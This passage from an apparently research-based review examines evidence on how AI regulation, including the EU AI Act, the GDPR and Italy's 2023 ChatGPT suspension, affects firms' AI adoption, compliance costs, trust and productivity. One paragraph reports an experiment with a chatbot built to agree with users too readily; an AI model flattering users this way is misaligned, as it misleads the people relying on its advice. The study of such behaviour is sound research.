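Their other objections don't depend on these figures. A company can estimate how often a machine will injure someone, but they doubt that any company can calculate the probability and severity of an infringement of fundamental rights. They would regulate AI by its degree of autonomy and extend ordinary civil liability to the rest. Companies would then face uncertain liability instead of costs before sale.

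The basic worry about small firms is sound. By the Commission's own figures, the average firm with fewer than ten employees produces €69,000 of value added a year. Even the low estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per AI system is about a tenth of that, and a new quality system would cost more than two years of value added.

Small firms get some relief. Outside assessors must take a company's size into account when setting fees, and the Commission planned free access to testing facilities and advice in regulatory sandboxes. It conceded that this help would not offset the whole cost. In November 2025 it proposed to extend privileges on technical documentation and quality management to companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in turnover, according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*.

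Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission expected simpler rules for small and medium-sized companies to save at least €225 million a year. This estimate was for the AI Omnibus as proposed, before Parliament and the member states amended it. It is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2021 estimate that the duties for high-risk systems would cost companies of all sizes no more than €500 million in 2025. Either the Commission underestimated the burden in 2021, or its newer estimate included costs that the earlier one left out. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the savings estimates for the whole Digital Omnibus package as too simple and one-sided, because negative effects could outweigh the savings.

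### Where firms say the burden arises

Cost tables are based on a known list of tasks for each duty, but much of what firms complain about in interviews with researchers is not knowing what the tasks are.

For the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants in September and October 2025. They spoke to start-ups, large companies and civil society groups, in fields from banking to car-making. Most supported the aims of the Act, and companies generally accepted the idea of sorting systems by risk. Their difficulties began when they tried to apply it:

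- They could not tell whether a particular system was high-risk.
- They found it unclear who is responsible when one company builds on another's model.
- They had to document the same thing under several laws, sometimes with conflicting definitions.
- They lacked guidance and an authority to ask.

Some firms told the researchers about avoiding AI or high-risk products, and about longer development times and sceptical investors. Others described vague compliance or calculated non-compliance, so a strict law may slow adoption less than its text suggests. A few saw compliance as a competitive advantage.

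The interviews can show what kinds of burden exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers chose participants for their variety. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. All the interviews took place before the high-risk duties applied. But the European Commission heard much the same from others. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) on the Omnibus notes that stakeholders often wanted clarity about how to apply the rules more than different rules.

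Many firms that could not develop an AI system themselves get AI from integrators, companies that build it into products and services for clients. In *How AI integrators translate AI regulation into innovation*, Soto-Acosta, Popa and Ros-Galvez (2026), researchers in Murcia, Spain, found that the seven integrators they studied saw regulation as both a constraint and a help. Uncertainty led these firms to prepare for the rules early and keep their procedures flexible, and those with more developed internal governance coped better.

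Although the seven integrators that adapted seem to contradict the model in which uncertainty makes a firm wait, they provide little evidence about the clients who decided not to buy. An integrator makes its money selling AI, so it loses more by waiting than a client does, and it can also charge for its knowledge of the rules.

### Simulating the uses that don't happen

An employer that gives up a hiring tool because of the AI Act spends nothing on compliance. Renda and colleagues noted that the total compliance cost falls if companies avoid regulated systems. The Act therefore looks less expensive by this measure when it discourages more AI use.

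Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tried to estimate the lost output instead. They used a method that Acemoglu had developed for the United States, which multiplies three numbers:

productivity gain = exposure × adoption × cost saving.

Exposure is the share of work, weighted by wages, that AI can do or speed up. Adoption here means the share of that work where using AI would be profitable, which differs from the adoption rates in surveys of firms or workers. The cost saving is the fall in production costs where people use AI. Acemoglu's values for the United States were 19.9%, 23% and 15%, which multiply to a gain of about 0.7%.

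Misch and colleagues lowered adoption to 18% on average for Europe, because wages are lower there and replacing or speeding up labour saves less. They kept Acemoglu's method for the cost saving but used a more optimistic measure of exposure, which counts tasks that AI could complete in half the time or less. In their preferred case, productivity in 31 European countries rises by 1.1% in total over five years. They ran 44 combinations of assumptions, and the results for Norway alone ranged from almost nothing to 5.1%.

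They then asked what rules would do to this gain. Wherever they judged that a rule applied, they cut exposure in half:

- For privacy law, they did this in three sectors that use a lot of data: information and communication, finance, and health and social work.
- For occupational licensing, they did it in jobs that a country reserves for people with particular qualifications.
- For the AI Act, they did it in occupations that involve high-risk tasks. They also did it for tasks that are hard for AI to learn, such as diagnosing a patient, because these might need the very large models on which the Act places extra duties.

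| Rules | Share of the gain lost | Percentage points lost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | About 10% | 0.11 |
| AI Act | About 15% | 0.17 |
| Occupational licensing | About 15% | 0.17 |
| All three | Well over 30% | More than 0.33 |

With all three sets of rules, the productivity gain falls from 1.1% to less than 0.8%. In this simulation, licensing rules, which get little attention in the debate on AI, reduce the gain as much as the AI Act does.

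The EU's annual output is roughly €18 trillion, so a loss of 0.17% is about €30 billion a year. That is about twenty times Renda and colleagues' highest estimate of what companies would spend on compliance and certification in 2025. If the simulation is right, nearly all of the Act's cost is output lost because people use less AI.

Misch and colleagues, however, assumed the halving rather than measuring it. They chose it as a middle course between no effect and a complete stop, and they call the calculation illustrative. Because the model multiplies its inputs, the loss is proportional to the assumed reduction. If the Act reduced exposure in the affected work by only 5%, the loss would be €3 billion. The simulation does show how much of the expected gain is at stake. Halving exposure in the affected work removes 15% of the gain, so about 30% of it comes from work that Misch and colleagues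 count as affected by the Act.

Misch and colleagues probably count too much work as high-risk. An occupation that involves high-risk tasks also involves ordinary ones, and the Act places almost no duties on a recruiter who uses AI to write letters. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that a rule could increase adoption by making buyers more confident, so every rule in it reduces productivity. Misch and colleagues say they have not weighed the benefits of the rules. Still, in *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025), a later article for the IMF, they warn that rigid regulation could prevent even these moderate gains.

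The 1.1% figure depends on old assumptions about AI. The adoption rate comes from a study of computer vision in which each firm runs its own AI model and the typical system costs two to three million dollars. A firm that pays for a monthly subscription doesn't have that expense. Misch and colleagues acknowledge that if AI became much cheaper, the US adoption rate could be around 80% instead of 23%, with gains three and a half times as large. The exposure measure dates from 2024 at the latest, and AI has become far more capable since.

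If the gain were larger, the same rules would cause a larger loss. If Europe's gain were three and a half times as large, it would be about 3.8%, and a 30% reduction would take away more than one percentage point. The share at risk could also change, depending on whether AI has improved more at regulated work such as diagnosis or at largely unregulated work such as coding.

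## Experiments on managers and users

The IMF simulation had to rely on an assumption about how strongly rules reduce AI use. Experiments can measure how people respond to a rule, because researchers randomly choose who hears about it and then compare the groups. In most experiments so far, however, people only say what they would do.

### Managers who read about regulation

For *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed US managers online in August 2019. They kept 1,245 of 2,610 responses, dropping non-managers, people at businesses with fewer than 50 employees and those who paid little attention. About 43% of the managers worked in healthcare, 39% in retail and wholesale, and 19% in the car and transport industries.

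Every manager first read that early adopters of AI were starting to profit from it. A control group then read that businesses need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of the law. Each of the other managers read about one kind of law:

- **A general AI law.** The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress, would make firms disclose how their AI systems work and report the effects on safety, fairness and privacy to a government agency.
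- **Sector rules.** Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to approve AI products before sale. Retail managers read that the Federal Trade Commission would probably make retailers assess and disclose the impact of their AI. Transport managers read that the road safety agency wanted to remove barriers and preferred voluntary guidance.
- **Existing law.** The law on negligence and on discrimination at work already applies to firms that use AI.
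- **Privacy law.** California's new privacy act would make firms disclose how they use and store personal data.

Lee and colleagues then asked the managers in how many business processes, from zero to ten or more, they would adopt AI in the following year. The average answer was 3.4. The table shows how each group differed from the control group. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the last two columns are roughly in standard deviations.

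| Text about | Processes with AI | Share of AI budget for strategy | Importance of safety | Importance of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | −0.55* (−16%) | +3.0 points* | +0.24* | +0.04 |
| Sector rules | −0.39 (−11%) | +2.2 points | +0.30* | +0.15 |
| Existing law | −0.62* (−18%) | +2.7 points | +0.25* | +0.01 |
| Privacy law | −0.44* (−13%) | +0.4 points | +0.19* | +0.13 |

Reminding managers of existing laws lowered their plans to adopt AI at least as much as telling them about a new general law did. The existing laws already applied to every manager in the survey, so the reminder can only have worked by drawing attention to them. Some of the effect of the other texts may have worked the same way. The result also casts doubt on the idea that a country can avoid deterring firms by relying on existing law, because a lawsuit in the news could remind managers of their legal risk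 just as the text did.

The texts had no significant effect on the total AI budget across the whole sample. Managers who read about the general law planned to spend more on AI strategy and on staff to run AI systems, and less on training employees and buying AI from vendors. Only the increase for strategy was clearly significant. Plans to hire more managers rose in all four groups, and the rise was significant in the groups that read about existing law or about privacy. Plans to hire other kinds of worker did not change significantly.

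*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024; first published online in 2022), the journal version of the study, gave more weight to the managers' ethical concerns. All four texts made managers take safety more seriously. Managers paid less attention to bias, even after reading the text on the general law, which explicitly mentions discrimination. Not all of the fall in planned adoption is a loss, because a rule has partly achieved its purpose if a manager drops a tool after thinking properly about its safety for the first time.

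### Do sector rules deter less?

Lee and colleagues concluded that sector rules deter adoption less than a general law does. They suggested that managers expect lower costs when a rule is tailored to their industry and comes from its existing regulator, whereas the text on the general law did not name an enforcing agency.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The two effects differ by 0.17 of a process, each has a standard error of about 0.25, and Lee and colleagues don't report testing that difference. The effect of sector rules was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

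The results by industry make the conclusion weaker still:

| Industry | General AI law | Sector rules |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | −18% | −3% |
| Retail and wholesale | −23% | −24% |
| Cars and transport | +6% | +5% |

The whole difference comes from healthcare, where only about 100 people read each text. Retail managers reacted as badly to their own regulator as to the general law. Transport managers did not plan to use less AI in either case, and the "sector rule" they read was mostly a promise of fewer rules.

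The healthcare result is odd, because approval before sale is about the strictest rule in the experiment. Healthcare managers may simply have expected the FDA to regulate AI anyway. Or managers who buy AI may have thought approval would burden the supplier but reassure them about quality, as in the model in which buyers cannot see quality. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

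Firm size mattered more consistently. Among firms with revenue below $10 million, all four texts reduced planned adoption, by 17% to 24%. Among larger firms the reductions were 2% to 12%, and none was statistically significant. This fits the argument that compliance costs weigh more on small firms. But the bill mainly covered firms with at least $50 million in annual receipts or personal data on more than a million consumers, so most of the small firms would have been exempt. The text did not mention these thresholds.

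### What stated plans can show

The managers spent about seven minutes on the survey, and nobody bought or cancelled anything. A firm making a real decision would ask its lawyers, check whether the law applied to it and see what its competitors were doing. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the same researchers, acknowledges that the findings concern intent rather than behaviour.

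The experiment also predates generative AI. In 2019 the researchers asked about machine learning, computer vision and language processing, which a firm would usually have introduced as a project that needed a manager's approval. An employee can now open a chatbot without anyone deciding to change a business process, so the results probably apply better to hiring software or diagnostic systems than to office assistants. The managers may also have understood the terms loosely. About three quarters said their business already used machine learning, three times the share of US employers that reported any AI use in late 2026.

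Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since chatbots became common. The closest later study, which shares an author with the original, is about jobs rather than regulation. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed videos to 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Evidence that AI displaces workers reduced managers' intended adoption and advocacy of AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, while evidence of productivity gains had no significant average effect. The general AI law in the 2019 experiment reduced planned adoption by about 0.2 standard deviations. Managers seem to scale back their stated plans in response to several kinds of discouraging news, and news of regulation may not have the largest effect.

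Researchers have rarely checked such plans against what firms then did. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), information about automation raised employers' plans to adopt AI by 13%, but the study did not record whether they went on to adopt it. It also found no effect on the employers' actual job advertisements, though their stated hiring plans had not changed either.

Asking managers one at a time also misses how firms influence each other. *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries, in which half were told how many similar firms had invested in AI. For each percentage point that a firm raised its estimate of the share of domestic peers investing, its own expected investment rate rose by 0.57 points. Estimates about foreign peers had no significant effect. A national rule that stops some firms from investing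 could therefore discourage others that would have followed them, while a rule that reassures the first buyers could encourage them.

### Labels and certificates

If rules reassure buyers, people should be more willing to use an AI product when somebody has checked it. Researchers have tested this mostly with certificates and labels, which are easier to show participants than a law.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products carried a traffic-light label that graded their trustworthiness from low to high. Better grades increased people's trust in the product, their intention to use it and how much money they thought it was worth. People rated products without a label about the same as those with a middle grade. An accurate label would therefore raise demand for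 trustworthy products and lower it for untrustworthy ones, so total use might not rise.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found in three experiments that a simple "trustworthy AI" label increased trust and the intention to use a system. A label that listed the principles behind it worked better. The first experiment had 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, with an average age of 28. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less, so in a voluntary scheme certified suppliers may gain partly at the expense of the rest. If the law made certification compulsory, every product on sale would have it and that advantage would disappear.

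A larger experiment found almost no effect. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group was told only that the adviser was an AI system. A second was told that the German testing body TÜV had certified the AI system, and a third that a mathematical proof guaranteed it followed the client's wishes. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

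| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three AI advisers were not statistically significant, but a modest effect is still possible. A rough calculation from these figures puts the true effect of verification between €3,000 less and €12,000 more. Participants with the verified adviser felt that they understood it better, but they didn't trust it more. Trust depended much more on the adviser's results, and differed substantially between people who then read that it had gained 10% a year and those who read that it had lost 3%.

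This result may differ from the other two for several reasons. Pfeuffer's participants could compare products with different grades, while each of Tausch and colleagues' participants saw a single adviser. The text about the certificate also warned that it did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, which was unlikely to reassure participants. Tausch and colleagues mention an earlier study of AI labels that had a null result and explained it by a "tipping point" beyond which a label adds nothing because people already trust the system enough. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes the idea slightly differently, with labels working best for moderately trustworthy systems and less well at either extreme. On either account, a certificate would do little for a product that people already trust.

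Warning labels can lower people's stated trust in a chatbot without much reducing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that agreed with them too readily. Labels that disclosed this tendency or its effects reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people said they were less likely to return. But the labels had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced them. A plain notice that they were dealing with AI had no detectable effect on any measure. The AI Act requires a similar notice for chatbots, so suppliers probably lose few users by complying.

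In a laboratory experiment, Boun My, Jacob and Lefebvre (2024, *AI devices and liability*) varied the legal rule on who was liable for accidents with an autonomous device. Consumers were less inclined to buy a fully autonomous device, which they could not control, when they were liable themselves. The researchers conclude that holding the producer liable gives consumers confidence. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the claim that a rule can increase adoption, because participants had to decide whether to buy. But they made that decision in a simplified game, and the rule covered who would pay for an accident, not the quality of the device.

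### From wanting rules to using AI

Surveys show that people want rules, and many say rules would increase their trust. In *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), respondents ranked national laws among the most important ways to increase trust, along with education and openness from AI providers. Companies are less sure. In a Deloitte survey of German firms reported by Tech Monitor, 35% expected the AI Act to increase trust in AI, 31% did not, and the rest were undecided.

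Rules can increase use in this way only if they increase trust and trust then increases use. The label experiments give mixed evidence on the first step. On the second, Tausch and colleagues found that people who trusted their adviser more also gave it more money, with trust accounting for 24% of the variation. But participants rated their trust after choosing how much to invest, so some may have adjusted the rating to fit the choice. Use can also create trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a US study in which people who had used AI before were more willing to accept it in public services.

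The growth of AI use in the United States is a serious objection to the whole argument. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view. Yet the Census Bureau found that the share of employers using AI rose from 17% to 25% in the year to November 2026, without a general federal AI law to reassure people. Unease about AI evidently does not stop people from using it, perhaps because the tools are useful, mistakes in something like a draft email are easy to correct, or employers choose the tools for them.

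The objection is strongest for these everyday uses. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still trust a program to summarise a meeting, but refuse to let one choose a medical treatment. The growth figures also cannot show whether use would have risen faster if people had trusted AI more. None of these experiments tested whether legal safeguards make people more likely to keep using a real AI product for high-stakes decisions.

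## Natural experiments with privacy law, a chatbot ban and approval rules

Researchers can also study what firms did when a real law changed. In a natural experiment, a change affects some firms and not others for reasons outside the study, which lets researchers compare the two groups. Because the firms aren't assigned at random, the result depends on how well the unaffected firms show what would have happened to the affected ones without the law.

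### Comparing two changes

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose that one of two countries passes a law on hiring software, and that the share of firms using such software develops as follows. (The figures are invented.)

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the law | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
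| Country without the law | 22% | 33% | +11 points |

Use grew by 6 points in the first country, under the law, and by 11 points in the other, so difference-in-differences estimates the law's effect at 6 − 11 = −5 points. Looking only at the first country would suggest that the law raised use by 6 points. Comparing the countries only afterwards would suggest that it lowered use by 7 points, but 2 points of that gap existed before the law.

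The method assumes that, without the law, use in the first country would also have risen by 11 points. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption and cannot test it directly, so they check whether use in the two countries moved together in earlier years. The estimate also depends on whether they assume equal growth in percentage points or in percent. If use would have grown by the same percentage in both countries, it would have reached 30% in the first, and the effect of the law is −4 points.

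The comparison also fails if the law affects the second country. If suppliers move their sales staff there, use falls in the first country and rises in the second, and the method counts the same shift twice.

### Less data and less computing under the GDPR

Economists have studied the GDPR more than any other digital law. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) uses a large cloud-computing provider's records to measure how much data firms stored and how much computing they did. For storage, it compares about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,000 that used only American ones, allowing for differences in industry and earlier use.

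The table shows the gap that had opened by the second year after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the resulting rise in production costs.

| Industry | Data stored | Computing | Production costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −25.3% | −15.0% | +0.62% |
| Services | −18.0% | −10.0% | +0.16% |
| Manufacturing | −40.4% | −32.2% | +0.08% |
| All industries studied | −25.7% | −15.4% | |

The first two columns are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate large falls. As ordinary percentages, the overall falls are about 23% for storage and 14% for computing. These falls are relative to the American firms, so European firms may still have stored more data each year.

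Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 22% rise in the price of data. Firms' total costs rose much less than their data use fell, because data makes up less than a quarter of what these firms spend on data and computing, and that spending is a small part of their total costs. The increase in total costs still adds up to €18.1 billion a year across EU firms in these industries. Manufacturers cut their data use the most but had the smallest cost increase, perhaps because they could more easily do without the data.

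The evidence for a causal effect is fairly strong. The two groups followed similar trends before May 2018, and cloud prices did not diverge afterwards. The results were similar for firms that used no other cloud provider and for start-ups, which rarely run their own servers, so firms probably did not just move their data elsewhere. Computing also fell, which would hardly have happened if firms had only deleted files they never used. But the study leaves out multinationals, and the records don't show what the data was for. Some of the fall may be an intended effect of the law, since a firm that keeps fewer personal records has fewer to lose in a breach.

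### Investment, apps and profits

Venture investors also reacted to the GDPR. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared investment in European and American start-ups between January 2014 and April 2019. The number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, and by about 31% for start-ups that rely heavily on data, according to a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, 2021).

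If American investors moved their money back to the US, this comparison would count the shift twice. But a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so double counting is a less likely explanation.

Later work points to American investors in particular. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, draft of June 2025) found that deals in the EU led by American investors fell by 20.6%. Deals by European investors fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant. Americans also joined more deals led by Europeans, which made up for some of the loss.

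In the current version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compare industries that rely heavily on data with those that don't, which removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally. Funding rounds with American but no European investors still fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries.

Apps are closer to everyday use than venture deals are, because people can't adopt an app that has been withdrawn. In their review of earlier research, Demirer and colleagues cite work by Janßen and others as evidence that the GDPR led developers to withdraw apps and discouraged them from making new ones. How much users lost depends on how widely the withdrawn apps were used, which a count of apps doesn't measure.

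Carl Frey and Giorgio Presidente studied firms' profits in 61 countries and found that, after the GDPR took effect, profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% on average at firms heavily exposed to EU markets, according to *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026). The effect was larger for small technology firms, while large ones showed no significant decline.

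Profits can fall by 8% when costs rise by less than 1%, because profits are only a small part of sales. A firm with sales of 100 and costs of 90 earns 10. If its costs rise by 0.62% and it cannot raise its prices, it loses about 0.56, or nearly 6% of its profit. A fall in sales would reduce profit further. For a typical manufacturer, though, the cost increase alone would reduce profit by less than 1%.

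Other findings are more favorable to privacy law or show no effect. Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite evidence that the GDPR increased demand for privacy-protecting technology, and that some privacy rules slightly raised consumers' trust. They also cite a shift from radically new products to smaller improvements, which a count of new products could miss. Demirer and colleagues mention one study in which advertisers could target people more effectively under the GDPR and another that found no short-term effect on internet infrastructure. These findings don't cancel the falls in data use and investment, but counting only the losses would overstate the law's harm.

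### What carries over from a data law to AI

The GDPR applies to any AI system that handles personal data, so some of its effects on AI are direct. Demirer's conference slides, *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”* (2026), cite the cloud study as evidence that regulatory costs may be one reason European firms use less AI than American ones.

That inference is reasonable for a bank that trains a fraud detection system on its customers' records. Such a system needs both stored data and computing, and firms cut back on both. Firms cannot easily substitute one for the other, so a rule that makes data more expensive also reduces their use of computing. The inference is weaker for a chatbot subscription, which a firm can use without building up a store of data. Demirer also stresses that workers often start using AI tools without formal approval, so the firm's compliance costs may not affect the decision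 at all. The main cloud results end in March 2020, before such tools existed.

The size of the GDPR's effects should not carry over to the AI Act, because the two laws differ in scope. The GDPR covers nearly every firm that has customers or staff in the EU, while the AI Act's heaviest duties cover a limited list of uses and fall mostly on suppliers. For example, a restaurant that uses AI to write menus has to protect its customers' data under the GDPR but has few duties under the AI Act.

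The timing of the GDPR's effects may be a better guide to the AI Act. Jia, Jin and Wagman found much smaller effects on start-up investment between the GDPR's adoption in 2016 and its application in 2018 than afterwards, although investment in consumer-facing start-ups had already fallen. Demirer and colleagues found almost no change in data use before the GDPR applied in May 2018, and then a gap that grew over about two years. If firms respond to the AI Act in the same way, most of the effect of its high-risk duties will appear only after December 2027, when the first of them apply.

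In the cloud study, Demirer and colleagues also found that the GDPR raised the cost of data more for smaller firms than for larger ones. In the profit study, large technology firms saw no significant decline in profits. These findings fit the argument that fixed compliance costs weigh more on small firms, though neither study covers AI rules.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to order OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its system. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

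The order is an unusually clean natural experiment. It came without warning, so firms had no time to prepare, and it affected only one country, so firms just across the border kept their access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the best-known result in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, a paper they have since replaced. Using data on just over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, they reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

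The replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), has a larger sample and reaches a different conclusion. It compares Italian users with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. The sample had more than 36,000 people, of whom about 23% did some productive work on the site on an average day. The estimated effect of the ban on that share in Italy was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from about −0.9 to +2.1 points, which rules out a fall of anything close to 50%.

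The average hides differences between programmers:

- Those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as less experienced, became about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day. This result is only weakly significant.
- Project owners accepted more of the changes that these programmers proposed. This result is much firmer and holds up after a correction for testing many outcomes at once.
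- Italian users as a whole became about a third less likely to close a reported problem on a given day, from a low starting point of 1.4%. Most of this fall came from experienced programmers.

One explanation is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often gave wrong answers to programming questions, and beginners lost time because they did not notice the errors. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. AI now writes code far better, so the result is a poor guide to what a ban would do today. The programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool that the order did not cover.

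Many Italians looked for ways round the block. On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were an estimated 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than they would have been without the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, was about 9% higher over the week. Searches don't show how many people got through, and many employers forbid such tools on work computers. Still, because of the workarounds, the study measures the effect of a partial loss of access, and a complete loss could have a larger effect.

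### Share prices and analysts during the ban

Investors seem to have thought the ban mattered. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms elsewhere in Europe by industry, size and profitability. They asked whether firms in fields where ChatGPT is most useful, such as information and professional services, did worse in Italy than elsewhere.

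Over the four weeks of the ban, the shares of these exposed Italian firms lost about 9% relative to the comparison. More than half of that gap reflects gains elsewhere in Europe, where exposed firms gained 4.7% relative to less exposed ones. Exposed Italian firms lost about 4% relative to other Italian firms. The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly.

The work lost in a month without one chatbot could hardly explain such a large fall in value. Investors may have taken the order as a sign that Italy would restrict AI further, and the shares had not noticeably recovered two months after the service returned. But the estimate gives large companies more weight, so news about a few of them could have moved it. Bertomeu and colleagues did check that exposed firms had not reacted the same way to earlier bad news for Italy, the downgrade of its credit outlook in August 2022.

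*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, comes closest to measuring AI use itself. It used tools that detect AI-written text on financial analysts' reports and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. This comparison is a strong design because any news about a company reaches both groups. The ban therefore seems to have reduced AI use in at least one profession, despite the workarounds.

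A sudden ban is nevertheless a poor model for the AI Act. During the ban, an Italian firm could not regain access by spending money on compliance, and it had no time to find a replacement. A compliance regime leaves the product on sale, gives firms notice and makes some uses more expensive. It can discourage investment for years, whereas many people can tolerate losing a tool for a month. The Italian studies are therefore better evidence of the value of ChatGPT in 2023 than of the burden of rules. The end of the ban looks more like ordinary regulation, because OpenAI changed its product and its customers got it back.

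### Approval rules and size thresholds

Under the AI Act, some products will need an assessment before they can be sold. The United States has long had such a requirement for medical devices. Vinals Musquera and Brennen report that, in a study by the economist Ariel Dora Stern, the first device of a new kind spent about a third longer in the approval process there than the devices that followed it. The delays shrank when the regulator published objective guidance on what it expected.

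A first device may be harder to assess because it is new, so unclear rules may not explain all of the extra time. The effect of the guidance suggests that they explain some of it, since writing down the criteria does not make a device simpler. But a regulator may publish guidance only once it understands a technology well, and that understanding would speed up approval even without the guidance.

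The extra delay weakens the incentive to go first, because the pioneer spends time finding out what the regulator will accept and its competitors then benefit from what it learns. A maker of AI diagnostic tools might therefore prefer to come second, which is another way that uncertainty encourages waiting. But approval is only one step towards adoption, and the study does not show whether hospitals bought more of the devices because a regulator had approved them.

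Researchers can also compare firms around the size at which a rule starts to apply. In France, many labour law duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used this threshold to study innovation, which they measured by patents. They found that the share of innovating firms drops sharply just below it. A firm with 48 employees has a reason not to grow, so it has less reason to develop something that would make it grow.

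This matters for AI rules because lawmakers often exempt small firms from some requirements. The Commission's proposal to extend some privileges under the AI Act to companies with up to 750 employees would help those companies, but it would also give a company with 740 a reason not to grow past the limit. The effect would probably be weaker than in France, where the duties cover much more than a few documents. Patents, like venture deals, measure the development of new products rather than the use of AI. A firm that wants to stay below a threshold might even use more AI, if AI lets it produce more without hiring.

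### Early studies of AI laws

Causal studies of laws written specifically for AI face harder problems, as the master's thesis *AI in Business* (Ion, 2025) illustrates. It used difference-in-differences to compare AI adoption by firms in France, which is subject to the AI Act, with adoption in the United Kingdom, which has no general AI law. It estimated that the Act lowered adoption in France by 35 percentage points.

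That number cannot be the effect of the law:

- **Timing.** The thesis treats 2024 as the first year under the Act. The Act became law that year, but its first duties applied only in February 2025. Any effect in 2024 would have to come from anticipation.
- **Size.** Only 15% of British firms used AI in September 2024, according to official figures that Ion also cites. A fall of 35 points is more than twice that rate.
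- **Data.** The adoption figures come from a data set on AI-generated content that an individual analyst compiled and posted on Kaggle, a data-sharing website. In these data, British adoption drops sharply, whereas the official figures show a rise of 5 points in the year to September 2024.
- **Sensitivity.** Before Ion adds control variables, such as an index of each country's AI governance, the estimated effect is positive. A result that changes sign in this way says little about the direction of the effect. The governance index may also reflect the Act itself, in which case controlling for it removes part of what the study is trying to measure.
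- **Chance.** The result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Two countries and a single year after the law also leave no way to separate the Act from anything else that changed in France or Britain in 2024.

Ion acknowledges that the sample is small and covers only a short period after the law. Better data would solve only some of the problems. The AI Act applies to all EU countries, so researchers need a comparison group outside the EU, but firms there that sell to Europe may also have to comply. The Act also arrived while generative AI was spreading quickly, at speeds that differed between countries. Adoption might have grown faster in a country with many office workers than in one with many factories, whatever either government did.

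State laws in the United States could allow a better comparison, because firms in neighbouring states share a national economy and mostly buy from the same suppliers. The comparison works only if suppliers don't change their products for the whole country in response to one state's law. Rules that cover a whole country at once, as China's do, leave no unaffected region to compare against.

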